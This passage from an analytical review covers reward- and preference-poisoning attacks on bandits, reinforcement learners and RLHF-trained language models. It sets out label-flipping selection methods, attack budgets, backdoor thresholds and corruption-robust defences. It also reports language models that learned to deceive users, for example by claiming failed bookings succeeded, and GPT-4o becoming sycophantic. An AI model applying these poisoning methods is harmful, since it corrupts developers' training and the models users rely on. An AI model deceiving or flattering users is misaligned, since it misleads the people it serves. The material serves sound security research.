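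Zhang and colleagues call an attack non-adaptive if $\delta$ depends only on the state, the action and the next state. This attacker still reacts to each move, like the oracle attacker in a bandit, but ignores the table. In effect, the attacker replaces the environment's rewards with another fixed set, which the learner has to discover. This may require trying every action in every state, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states.

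Their running example shows why. The learner moves left or right along a chain of five states, losing 0.1 for each move and earning 1 at the goal, so without an attack it learns to head right. Suppose the attacker needs it to visit a state three steps to the left. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two actions, the learner steps left by chance 5% of the time. Three such steps in a row happen about once in 8,000 tries, and each additional step makes this 20 times rarer. A fixed attack could reward moving left, but the attacker couldn't withdraw that reward once it was no longer needed.

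The adaptive attacker reads the table and leads the learner to one target state at a time, starting with the one farthest from the start. At each step, the attacker changes the reward by just enough to put the desired action ahead of the others in the table, or to put an unwanted action behind. Once the learner has adopted the target action in one state, the attacker preserves it and leads the learner to the next. If $\Delta$ is large enough never to restrict these changes, the expected cost is at most

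$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\left(k\,H\,|A|\,|S|\;+\;D_\varepsilon\,\frac{|A|^{k+1}}{\varepsilon^{k}}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of target states, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is the longest possible episode. $D_\varepsilon$ is the longest expected journey between two states for a learner that heads for its destination but still explores at random. In a grid of squares, this journey grows no faster than the square of the number of states, so the whole bound is polynomial in $|S|$. But $k$ appears in the exponent. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20, so the attack is fast only when the attacker cares about few states.

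In simulations of the five-state chain, the difference was large when the attacker could make large changes.

| Attack | Limit on each change | Steps off target, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, from the proof | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved by a reinforcement learning algorithm | 1 | 13 |

A limit of 1 lets the attacker change any reward by up to the value of the goal. Fixed rules gained little from a higher limit, so the different limits in the table explain only a small part of the difference. At a limit of 0.1, though, the adaptive attacks did no better than fixed rules. With a limit of 2 and chains of three to twelve states, the attack cost of the best fixed rule the researchers found grew roughly exponentially with chain length, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

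According to the abstract, non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but the theorem gives only an upper bound on the steps they need. The evidence that no fixed rule does better comes from the simulations. An adaptive attack also needs a plan for leading the learner. In four experiments, the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm to design an attack from scratch, and none of the resulting attacks forced all the target actions.

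The exponential gap comes from the learner having to move between states, and a bandit has only one state. Preference training on a fixed dataset doesn't involve moving between states either, since the pairs stay the same whatever the model learns. The nearest counterpart in online RLHF is a response the model hardly ever writes, which annotators can't reward until it appears.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on an in-context learner

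Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, compared the two kinds of adaptive attacker at the same nominal budget. Their learner is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that processes picks and rewards instead of text. After training on many different bandits, it can learn a new one from the history it reads, without any change to its weights.

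In each test, the learner faced five arms for 500 rounds, and the attacker could change the reward in a random 40% of them. The fixed-rule attacker added a set amount to the reward for each arm. The adaptive attacker was a second transformer that read the true history of the game. Both aimed to lower the learner's true reward and had no particular target arm. The budget, a soft limit on the overall size of the shifts, was high enough to move all five arms by about 1.3 each, although their true averages lay between 0 and 1.

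The table gives the learner's regret, with 95% confidence intervals over ten repetitions. Picking arms at random would give a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm that uses the rewards so far to draw a plausible average for each arm, then picks the arm with the highest draw. The researchers trained the attackers in the first three rows against a defended transformer, and those in the last row against Thompson sampling.

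| Learner | Adaptive attacker | Fixed-rule attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to resist fixed-rule attacks | 88.1 ± 20.0 | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |
| Transformer trained to resist adaptive attacks | 37.1 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 21.3 ± 9.0 |
| Transformer without a defence | 97.9 ± 18.6 | 61.6 ± 8.0 | 12.1 ± 0.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.2 ± 26.7 | 94.3 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 0.7 |

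The adaptive attacker did almost four times as much damage as the fixed rule to a learner that had trained only against fixed rules. Against Thompson sampling there was no clear difference, because the fixed rule already raised its regret tenfold. The undefended transformer fell in between, though neither attacker had trained against it. Adapting helped most where the learner had already learned to discount a simpler attack, and training against adaptive attackers removed nearly all of that weakness. Because the attackers could corrupt 40% of the rewards, the comparison can't show whether adapting also lets an attacker succeed with a much smaller budget.

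### Choosing which labels to flip

An annotator who works on a finished dataset can't adapt but can still choose carefully which labels to flip. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the widest test of such choices. Its attacker flips labels without changing the responses, to make a reward model score a target outcome higher (promotion) or lower (demotion). An outcome may be a response, a robot's movement or a product review. The success rate of a promotion attack is the share of other outcomes that the poisoned model scores no higher than the target. To make the task hard, the researchers promoted the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest.

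They chose the labels in two ways. The gradient-based method treats each label as a number that can vary continuously and estimates how a small change to it would shift the finished reward model. Writing $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for its training loss and $\tilde\delta$ for the label changes, the estimate is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tilde\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{d\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}}{d\tilde\delta}$$

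where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The attacker repeats the calculation from several random starting points, averages the results and flips the labels with the largest values. For a reward model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so Wu and colleagues did not use this method on language models.

The distance-based method flips pairs whose rejected outcome closely resembles the target, which trains the reward model to favour outcomes like the target. The method measures resemblance by raw features, by a clean model's internal representation, or by how close the two outcomes' clean rewards are.

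Wu and colleagues tested these methods on language-model safety, control tasks (simulated robots and Atari games) and product recommendations. The table shows the best promotion attack in each case. The flip counts are calculated from the dataset sizes and, for the language model, assume that the researchers trained on all 30,000 pairs.

| Task | Preference pairs | Success | Flips | Better method |
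|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, LLaMA-7B | 30,000 | 100% at a rate of 0.3% | 90 | Only distance-based tested |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,250 | About 90% at 10% | 125 | Gradient-based |
| Reacher and Walker2D (robots) | 1,250 | Just over 50% at 10% | 125 | Gradient-based |
| Atari games | Not comparable | Nearly 50% at 5% | Not comparable | Little difference |
| Product reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 100% at 5% | 225 | Distance-based |
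| Product reviews, linear model | 4,500 | 100% at 10% | 450 | Gradient-based, slightly |

The language model's reward model could be poisoned at the lowest rate, but the number of flipped labels was not much smaller than in the other experiments. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset, which covers a limited set of prompts and contains many nearly identical responses. Flipping the labels of responses similar to the target therefore also affects the target. The attacker's goal was also much narrower than a backdoor or a general preference for harm, since the attacker only had to change how the model scored a single response. The researchers ran the language-model experiment once and repeated the others five times.

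The effect persisted after reinforcement learning. The clean model gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time, while the finished language model gave it 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% (300 flips), 93.5% at 3% and 99% at 5%. No lower rate was reported for this stage, so the smallest effective number of flips is unknown.

No selection method was reliably best. A gradient-based variant that started from a pre-trained network had almost no success on the robot tasks, but the same approach was the stronger gradient-based variant on product reviews with a linear model. Among the distance measures, raw features did worst in the Atari game Breakout and best in Qbert. An attacker who can't try several methods on similar data could easily pick a poor one. On the robot and Atari tasks, success fell slowly as the attacker knew less of the dataset.

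An annotator may see only the pairs assigned to them, but a few annotators can cover a lot of data. Wu and colleagues note that just 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the full safety dataset, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote on each pair. Removing outliers, removing high-loss pairs and randomising the labels each left the language-model attack almost fully effective at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Randomising worked better on product reviews, where it cut the success rate of the promotion attack from 100% to about 60% when 10% of the data was poisoned.

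The reported experiments compare selection methods with one another but not with random flips, so they show what well-chosen flips can do but not how many more flips an attacker would need if they were chosen at random.

### Doing the same damage with fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues started from an attack that already works and asked how few flips would have the same effect. Their reward model is linear in $n$ features. For $N$ preference pairs, let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose column $i$ holds the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$. Let $\theta_O$ list the honest probabilities that annotators prefer the first response in each pair, and let $\theta_A$ list the same probabilities after the existing attack.

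The labels affect the trained reward model only through the $n$ sums in $\Phi\theta$, one for each feature. Any other set of labels with the same sums produces the same reward model. Suppose, for example, that the feature difference in pair 3 equals those in pairs 1 and 2 added together. Flipping pair 3 then has exactly the same effect as flipping the other two. The attacker can look for all such savings at once by solving

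$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad -\theta_O\le\zeta\le \mathbf 1-\theta_O$$

where $\zeta$ is the change to each label probability, and the last condition keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If the cost is the total amount of change, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Finding the smallest set of whole flips is NP-hard in Yang and colleagues' DPO model. Kusaka and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing fractional labels, as if many people had labelled every pair, and then rounding the solution.

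They also bounded the minimum cost. Let $u=\Phi^{\dagger}\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O)$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. Multiplying by $\Phi^\dagger\Phi$ removes the part of the attack that cancels out across the pairs and leaves the part that the reward model registers. The attacker must then change the labels by at least

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\max_i |u_i|}$$

in total. Their upper bound never exceeds the cost of the original attack. With one plain label of 0 or 1 per pair, however, it generally equals that cost, so it doesn't guarantee a saving. In tests on synthetic data, the method started to save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. A reward model with more features is harder to attack cheaply, because the attacker has more sums to match.

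Kusaka and colleagues measured the savings on language models by applying their method to the flips from RankPoison, an attack that makes answers longer. RankPoison's poisoning rate was 5%. They trained three models with DPO on two datasets, and they report answer length as the average increase over a clean model.

| Dataset | Model | Reduction in flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
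|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The largest reduction was from a 5% rate to about 3.5%, or from roughly 8,000 flips to 5,600. It also halved the attack's effect, so making fewer of the original flips might have worked as well. For the two Llama models on the same dataset, the loss of effect is within the range that repeated runs would produce. On a third dataset, with fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

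The theory covers a reward model whose features stay fixed, whereas DPO changes the whole network. Kusaka and colleagues show that if the network can reshape its features freely, the attacker may in the worst case have to match only one sum instead of $n$. The attacker would then need to poison far less data, but they consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training.

### Why selection pays under DPO and not under PPO

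The measured benefit of choosing the pairs depends heavily on the training method and the goal.

| Selection | Alternative | Poisoning rates compared | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By DPO score, backdoor, DPO | Random pairs | 0.5% to 1% against 4% to 5% | Four- to tenfold, depending on the measure |
| By DPO score, no trigger, DPO | Random pairs | 25% against 50% | Twofold |
| By difference in harmfulness, backdoor, PPO | Random pairs | Failed at 3%, where random pairs needed 4% to 5% | Less than 1.7-fold, if any |
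| Reduced RankPoison flips, DPO | RankPoison | 3.5% to 4.6% against 5% | 1.1- to 1.4-fold, with a weaker effect in some runs |

The first and third rows differ most, although both attackers picked the pairs whose two responses a clean model scored furthest apart. A better ranking of the pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the tenfold reduction.

The cause more likely lies in what happens after the labels enter training. Under DPO, an influential pair changes the language model directly. Under PPO, it changes only the reward model, and choosing more harmful pairs doesn't add any triggered prompts to the language model's training. At a rate of 3%, the trigger already reversed the oracle's reward model almost completely, so selection could improve little there.

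If this is right, selection should help under PPO when an attack needs no trigger, because every prompt then gives the language model a chance to earn the corrupted reward. RankPoison fits this prediction, since at the same 5% rate it lengthened answers more often than randomly chosen flips of the same kind. The evidence is limited, because the backdoor experiments have only one run per setting and the oracle attack has a PPO result at only one rate.

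Selection can also do worse than random sampling at low poisoning rates, as it did for Rando and Tramèr's reward model at 0.5%. The most harmful pairs may be too similar for the model to learn a rule that covers other kinds of request, whereas a random sample is more varied.

### What adapting could add to a preference attack

On a fixed dataset, theory suggests that an attacker gains little by watching training. In Yang and colleagues' log-linear model of DPO, each flipped label shifts the gradient by an amount that stays constant throughout training, so the attacker can calculate it in advance. If training runs until the weights converge, flips chosen along the way can't beat the best set chosen beforehand. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes as the weights move, so an attacker who could re-rank the remaining pairs during training might do somewhat better. That attacker would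 need access to the developer's training run, which an annotator doesn't have.

Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Baumgärtner and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues all fixed their poison before the training stage it was meant to corrupt. None compared adaptive and static attacks on a language model's preference training at the same budget. Their thresholds therefore apply to attackers who act once. Choosing which examples to poison reduced the amount of poison needed by anywhere from nothing to about tenfold, and this is the only measured indication of how much a better-informed attacker could gain.

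## What happens when the model being trained writes the responses?

In online RLHF, an attacker among the annotators can watch how the model changes and adapt, as a bandit attacker does. Each false label also affects what the model writes next. Researchers have proved that such an attack works in a simplified setting and tested it in a small grid world. With language models, they have tested an attacker over one round of training and many rounds without an attacker, but apparently not an attacker over many rounds.

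### An attack on a learner that requests comparisons

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), Yang, Lyu and colleagues attacked the preference-to-reward interface (P2R). Wang, Liu and Jin proposed P2R in 2023 so that reinforcement learning algorithms built for numerical rewards could learn from comparisons. P2R works with trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory would be a whole response, and each token would be an action.

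P2R first records a random reference trajectory $\tau_0$. It also keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the feedback so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R does one of three things:

- If it has already estimated that reward, it returns the stored figure.
- If the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how much better $\tau$ is than $\tau_0$, it returns that difference.
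- Otherwise, annotators compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. If a share $\bar o$ of the results favours $\tau$, P2R estimates the difference in reward as $\ln(\bar o/(1-\bar o))$ and discards the reward functions that fit this estimate badly.

People label trajectories only in the last case. With high probability, they label at most $d$ trajectories, where $d$ is the Eluder dimension, a measure of how hard it is to predict one reward from others. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two reward functions can agree closely on all the earlier ones and still differ noticeably on that one. If every trajectory is a single action in a single state, and the rewards are unrelated, $d$ is roughly the number of state-action pairs.

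The attacker intercepts the comparisons before they reach P2R and wants the learner to adopt a target policy, which fixes one action for each state. Writing $r^*$ for the true reward, the attacker passes on results drawn as follows:

$$\tilde o(\tau,\tau_0)\sim\begin{cases}\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau_0))\big) & \text{if the target policy could produce }\tau\\[2pt] \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(-r^*(\tau_0))\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

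The first line leaves the true result unchanged. The second makes every other trajectory appear to have zero reward. True rewards are never negative, so the target policy becomes the best one, and a learner that works properly will find it. Jun and colleagues' oracle attack on bandits also leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and lowers those of the other arms.

This attacker needs much more power than an ordinary annotator has. It must control every comparison of an off-target trajectory, recognise which trajectories the target policy could produce, and know the true reward of the reference. If the reference is off target, its true reward must be zero.

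Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that the learner's final policy has a value within $\epsilon$ of the target's under the false rewards. They also state that the learned policy differs from the target by at most $\epsilon/H$, where $H$ is both the number of steps and the highest possible reward. Their proof of this bound assumes that the target earns the full reward $H$. For a target that earns only $r$, the same inequality gives $\epsilon/r$, so the guarantee is weaker for a poor target, which is the kind an attacker would usually want.

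The limit on the number of false labels is

$$\text{Cost}\;\le\;d\cdot m\;=\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^2\alpha^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible differences in reward, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The length of the run doesn't appear in this limit.

### The grid-world test

The researchers tested the attack on an 11 by 11 grid. An agent starts in the centre and takes five steps in each episode. The average reward is 0.8 for moving right, 0.7 for up, 0.3 for left, 0.2 for down and 0.5 for staying put. The agent takes the action it intends 90% of the time and otherwise takes one of the five at random. Each comparison concerns one action in one square, so there are 605 trajectories and $d=605$. The reference is moving down from the centre. The learning algorithm, UCBVI-BF, extends the idea behind UCB to problems with many states.

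Without an attack, the agent took the best action, moving right, in 97.7% of 25 million steps. The attacker wanted the agent to move down everywhere, which is the worst policy on the grid. Under attack, the agent moved down far more often than right, and the number of attacked trajectories grew more slowly than the total. The results are averages over five runs. The paper plots the action counts under attack on a logarithmic scale and doesn't give an exact success rate.

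### A small share of steps but a large share of labels

Yang, Lyu and colleagues attribute the small attack budget to the learner exploiting the policy it estimates to be best. That explains why bandit attacks need only small budgets, but the paper's bound doesn't rely on it. The bound assumes the attacker must falsify every trajectory that annotators compare. The budget stays limited because P2R stores each estimate and never requests comparisons for the same trajectory twice.

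Honest labels therefore stop arriving as well. As the run gets longer, the attacker's share of the agent's steps falls towards zero, but the attacker's share of the human labels stays the same. If the agent tries every action in every square, the attacker interferes with the labels for 484 of the 605 trajectories, or 80%.

Many of the results the attacker passes on would match the honest ones by chance, so 80% overstates the share of labels flipped. The paper's rewards allow a better estimate. For each action, the table shows how often honest annotators would prefer it to the reference, how often the attacker reports that they did, and the smallest share of labels the attacker would have to flip to produce the reported rate.

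| Action | Honest share | Reported share | Fewest flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 45% | 20% |
| Up | 62% | 45% | 17% |
| Stay | 57% | 45% | 12% |
| Left | 52% | 45% | 7% |
| Down (target) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Averaged over the five actions, the version that flips the fewest human labels flips about 11% of them. The paper's version, which draws new results without looking at the honest ones, would change about 41%. Both figures are higher than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed under PPO.

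The number of labels is also far beyond anything people could supply. The theorem about the attack gives $m$ only as an order of magnitude, but the part of the paper on a defence states the constant:

$$m=\frac{256\,d\,\ln(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon_0^2\,\alpha^2}$$

With the paper's settings of $d=605$, $\delta=0.01$, $\epsilon_0=0.0025$ and $\alpha=0.196$, the formula gives about $8\times10^{12}$ comparisons for each trajectory, which consists of one action in one square. That is roughly a thousand comparisons from every person alive. All 605 trajectories would take about $4.8\times10^{15}$. Without the formula's constants, each trajectory would still need about 28 billion.

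The figure is so high because UCBVI-BF tolerates an error of only 0.005 in the rewards, and to guarantee this the proof requires each estimate to be accurate to about 0.000025. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The grid-world experiment could use these settings because a simulation can draw the average of 8 trillion results as a single random number. In practice, a method might work with far fewer comparisons than its proof requires. Until someone tests that, the result supports the claim that the attack budget need not grow with the length of the run, but it doesn't show that an attacker could succeed by corrupting a small fraction of the labels. Language-model developers also usually collect only one label for each pair of responses.

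### An annotator can reward only what the model produces

A language model under RLHF samples responses from its current probabilities, whereas UCB tries every arm at least once and UCBVI-BF seeks out actions it has rarely taken. Annotators can only choose among the sampled responses, which is the exploration limit. Suppose an attacker rates 1,000 responses and waits for one particular kind. The attacker is almost certain to see it if the model writes it 1% of the time, but the chance falls to 63% at a rate of 0.1% and to 0.1% at a rate of one in a million.

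Attackers with a fixed dataset can avoid the limit by writing the poisoned responses, as Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker did, or by flipping labels on harmful responses already in the data, as Rando and Tramèr did. The limit applies again when the language model has to produce the attacker's answers itself.

An online attacker whose target response is rare can either write prompts that make it common or reward responses that come slightly closer to it in each round. If training raised the odds of a response fivefold per round, as in the earlier model of iterative DPO, a one-in-a-million response would be more likely than not after nine rounds. But each round would need examples of the response to reward, and the early rounds would rarely contain any.

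### Ratings from an ordinary user

Hillel and colleagues tested the first way with an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker writes prompts that produce the wanted answer about half the time and an ordinary answer otherwise, then rewards only the wanted answer.

Why half? Feedback can't reinforce an answer that never appears, and it has nothing to add if the model already gives that answer every time. A simplified model with two possible answers makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability of the wanted answer. Training on one example of it raises its log-odds in proportion to the gradient of $\ln p$, which is $1-p$, and the attacker sees such an example in a share $p$ of conversations. The average effect per conversation is therefore proportional to

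$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. It falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%.

The method produced the wanted answer 43% of the time in OpenAI's GPT-5 (150 samples), 47% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% in Zephyr 7B. The GPT-5 test was only a check that a much stronger model responds to the prompts in the same way. To collect 100 examples, an attacker needs about 200 conversations if the model gives the wanted answer half the time, and about 10,000 if it does so 1% of the time.

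In the main training runs, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In a comparison run, the attacker had privileged access and could put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data. The table gives the share of wanted answers from Zephyr.

| Attacker's goal | Training method | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
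|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, privileged access | KTO | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, prompts and ratings only | KTO | 5% | 51% to 65% | Original answers return |
| False financial news, prompts and ratings only | KTO | 34% | 80.7% | Original answers return |
| Insecure code, prompts and ratings only | KTO | Not given | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, prompts and ratings only | DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

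With privileged access, the attack made the model repeat the false claim almost every time, even when the question was open-ended. The same number of ratings on elicited answers did not change the model's open-ended answers. Training can therefore plant the claim, and most of the attack's effect is probably lost when the model goes from the attacker's unusual prompts to the plain question that other people ask. In support of this explanation, adding the plain question to the end of the attacker's prompt raised the multiple-choice figure from 51% to 65%.

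Raising the share of poisoned ratings did little to close the gap. For the invented animals and the false news, open answers reverted even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned.

DPO had a weak effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, since the 11% rate after training is close to the 5% rate before it. Their figures therefore don't support their description of the DPO results as comparable to those for KTO. The weak effect agrees with the DPO results in Wu and colleagues' BenchDoor study.

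The attack with false financial news still worked on multiple-choice questions at the lowest rate tested, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones. A popular chatbot could collect far more than 10,000 ratings between updates, and the experiment didn't test whether 100 false ones would still have an effect among that many.

The experiment also simulates the exchange between user and model. The researchers first measured elicitation separately, then used a script to build the training data from prepared true and false statements and label it by rule. They trained each model only once, so the attacker could not interact with it again after an update.

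### Many rounds without an attacker

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the second way around the exploration limit. There was no attacker, but some simulated users gave high ratings to harmful answers. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users and was then trained with KTO on the conversations with especially good or especially bad ratings. The updated model then talked to more users.

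The conversations covered therapy-style chats, failed travel bookings, advice on risky choices and politics. The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting. It explored only through random sampling, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the booking conversations, for example, the model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at finding small changes to harmless answers that raise the rating. If so, exploration limits what the model can learn over several rounds much less than its low initial chance of giving a fully harmful answer would imply.

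In the therapy-style setting, the researchers also reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful answers to 2%. The model learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while it treated the others properly. The researchers compare this to a backdoor that forms without an attacker. As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, all the feedback in the affected context favours the harmful behaviour, so the other 98% of users do little to correct it. The 2% share of users is not a 2% poisoning rate, because each round trained only on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.

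Adding honest data from outside the loop, taken from Anthropic's preference data and PKU-SafeRLHF, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even in runs where it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models nevertheless scored better on standard safety tests. General safety data seem to offer much less protection than the honest comparisons in the earlier model of iterative DPO, which directly paired the attacker's target with a better response.

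*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planted trait grows by itself. The researchers used DPO to give a small Qwen3 model a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, they marked responses from the latest model as preferred and responses from the original model as rejected. When each cycle continued from the previous model, the trait grew stronger under a wide range of settings and sometimes became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly stayed level or faded. It grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

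Every label in this experiment favoured the newer model, so no honest annotator resisted the change, and the experiment doesn't show how many labels an attacker would have to flip. It does show that whether changes accumulate from one round to the next can depend on the choice of starting point. The earlier worked model assumed an answer to that question. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes one way errors may carry over: if each round's model becomes the reference for the next, any bias from noisy preferences becomes part of the next training objective. A restart removes that path, but it would not remove false labels from a dataset that the developers reuse in later rounds.

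Roe and colleagues used small datasets and judged each trait on only 12 questions. A language-model judge found that answers in the growing runs stayed coherent, but their sentences became very short, which a developer might notice.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) comes close to combining several rounds with an attacker, but it tests adaptive poisoning on a linear reward model that scores text features from BERT, a small, older language model. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reviewed attacks on RLHF in their paper on robust DPO and cited only the grid-world study for the online case.

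### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed model has also changed in response to user feedback, without any known attack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

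The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the sycophancy. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

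The checks before release missed the problem. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. A test based on user ratings is a weak check on training that uses the same kind of ratings, because both reward the same fault.

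An attack budget can't be calculated from the episode because OpenAI didn't publish the number of ratings or the weight it gave them, and it changed several things at once. Many users also pushed in the same direction, whereas attackers would be a small minority. Agreeable answers were already common, so the exploration limit had no effect.

Ordinary feedback can also favour what an attacker wants. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' written replies to chatbot answers, rather than button ratings, in two large collections of real conversations. They compared 1,000 messages that had led to praise with 1,000 random messages from each collection, and found the first group slightly more toxic. When they read those messages, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In one collection, many of the messages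 that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety training. A developer who trained on that praise would reinforce harmful answers even without an attacker. An attacker with the same goal would face less opposition from honest feedback than one poisoning a dataset labelled for harmlessness.

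## How much corruption can a learner built to resist it tolerate?

The bandit attacks described so far succeed against algorithms that treat every reward as genuine. An attacker needs a far larger budget to steer a learner designed to tolerate some false feedback. Standard RLHF may have some of the same protective features by accident, which would help explain why small amounts of poisoned data often fail against it.

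### A guarantee with two terms

The standard guarantee for a corruption-robust learner has the form

$$\text{Regret}(T)\;\le\;a\sqrt T+b\,C$$

up to logarithmic factors. $C$ is the attacker's total corruption, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the problem. The first term is the loss that the learner might suffer without any attack. The second means that each unit of corruption costs the learner at most about $b$ units of reward.

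According to Di and colleagues' comparison of earlier results, the first bound of this kind, from 2018, multiplied $\sqrt T$ by the corruption instead of adding the two. With 42,537 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is about 206, so a corruption of 100 gives 20,600 when multiplied and 306 when added.

A learner that picks a target arm in nearly every round, when that arm is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, has a regret of about $\Delta T$. The guarantee rules this out unless the attacker spends at least

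$$C\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta T-a\sqrt T}{b}$$

This minimum grows in proportion to $T$, so the corrupted share of the feedback can't shrink towards zero as it does against UCB.

In the earlier example of two arms with a gap of 1, changes totaling about 129 were enough to steer UCB for 42,537 rounds. If $a$ and $b$ were both 1, a robust learner facing the same attack would lose at most about 335, less than 1% of what UCB loses. The attacker would need a budget of about 42,300 to make the robust learner pick the worse arm almost every time.

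However, no theorem provides $a=b=1$. In the versions closest to RLHF, both constants grow with the number of features $d$, and the proofs leave out logarithmic factors. The table gives the smallest budget the guarantee would allow for the same attack if $a=b=d$, and again if both terms include a factor of $\ln T$, which is about 10.7.

| Features $d$ | Budget, no logarithmic factor | Budget, one factor of $\ln T$ |
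|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,331 (99.5% of rounds) | 3,785 (8.9%) |
| 10 | 4,047 (9.5%) | 193 (0.45%) |
| 100 | 219 (0.5%) | No protection |
| 207 or more | No protection | No protection |

The percentages assume that each corruption has size 1. The same formula gives anything from nearly all the rounds to none, depending on $d$ and one logarithm. The 219 in the third row is close to the 212 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack only by coincidence, and another choice of $d$ would have matched their 5%. For a network with billions of weights, the first term is many times larger than $T$, so the guarantee is vacuous even without an attacker.

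### Linear bandits

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved a guarantee for bandits whose arms share weights. Their attacker knows the true weights and sees the chosen arm and its random noise before altering the reward. $C$ is the total size of these changes.

The algorithm runs in epochs, each about twice as long as the one before. In each epoch it picks a small set of arms whose features cover all the arms still in play, and tries each at least a minimum number of times. It then estimates the weights from that epoch alone, so earlier false rewards don't carry over. It drops every arm that trails the best one by more than a margin, which includes an allowance proportional to $C$ divided by the epoch's length. An arm that looks bad only because of the attack therefore stays in play until the epochs are long enough to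 outweigh the false rewards.

If the learner knows $C$, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dT\ln(k/\delta)}+C\,d^{3/2}\ln T$$

where $k$ is the number of arms and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. No learner could remove the dependence on $C$. An attacker can set every reward to zero for the first $C$ rounds, during which the learner can only guess. Bogunovic and colleagues also constructed bandits with $d$ arms in which every algorithm loses an amount of order $Cd$.

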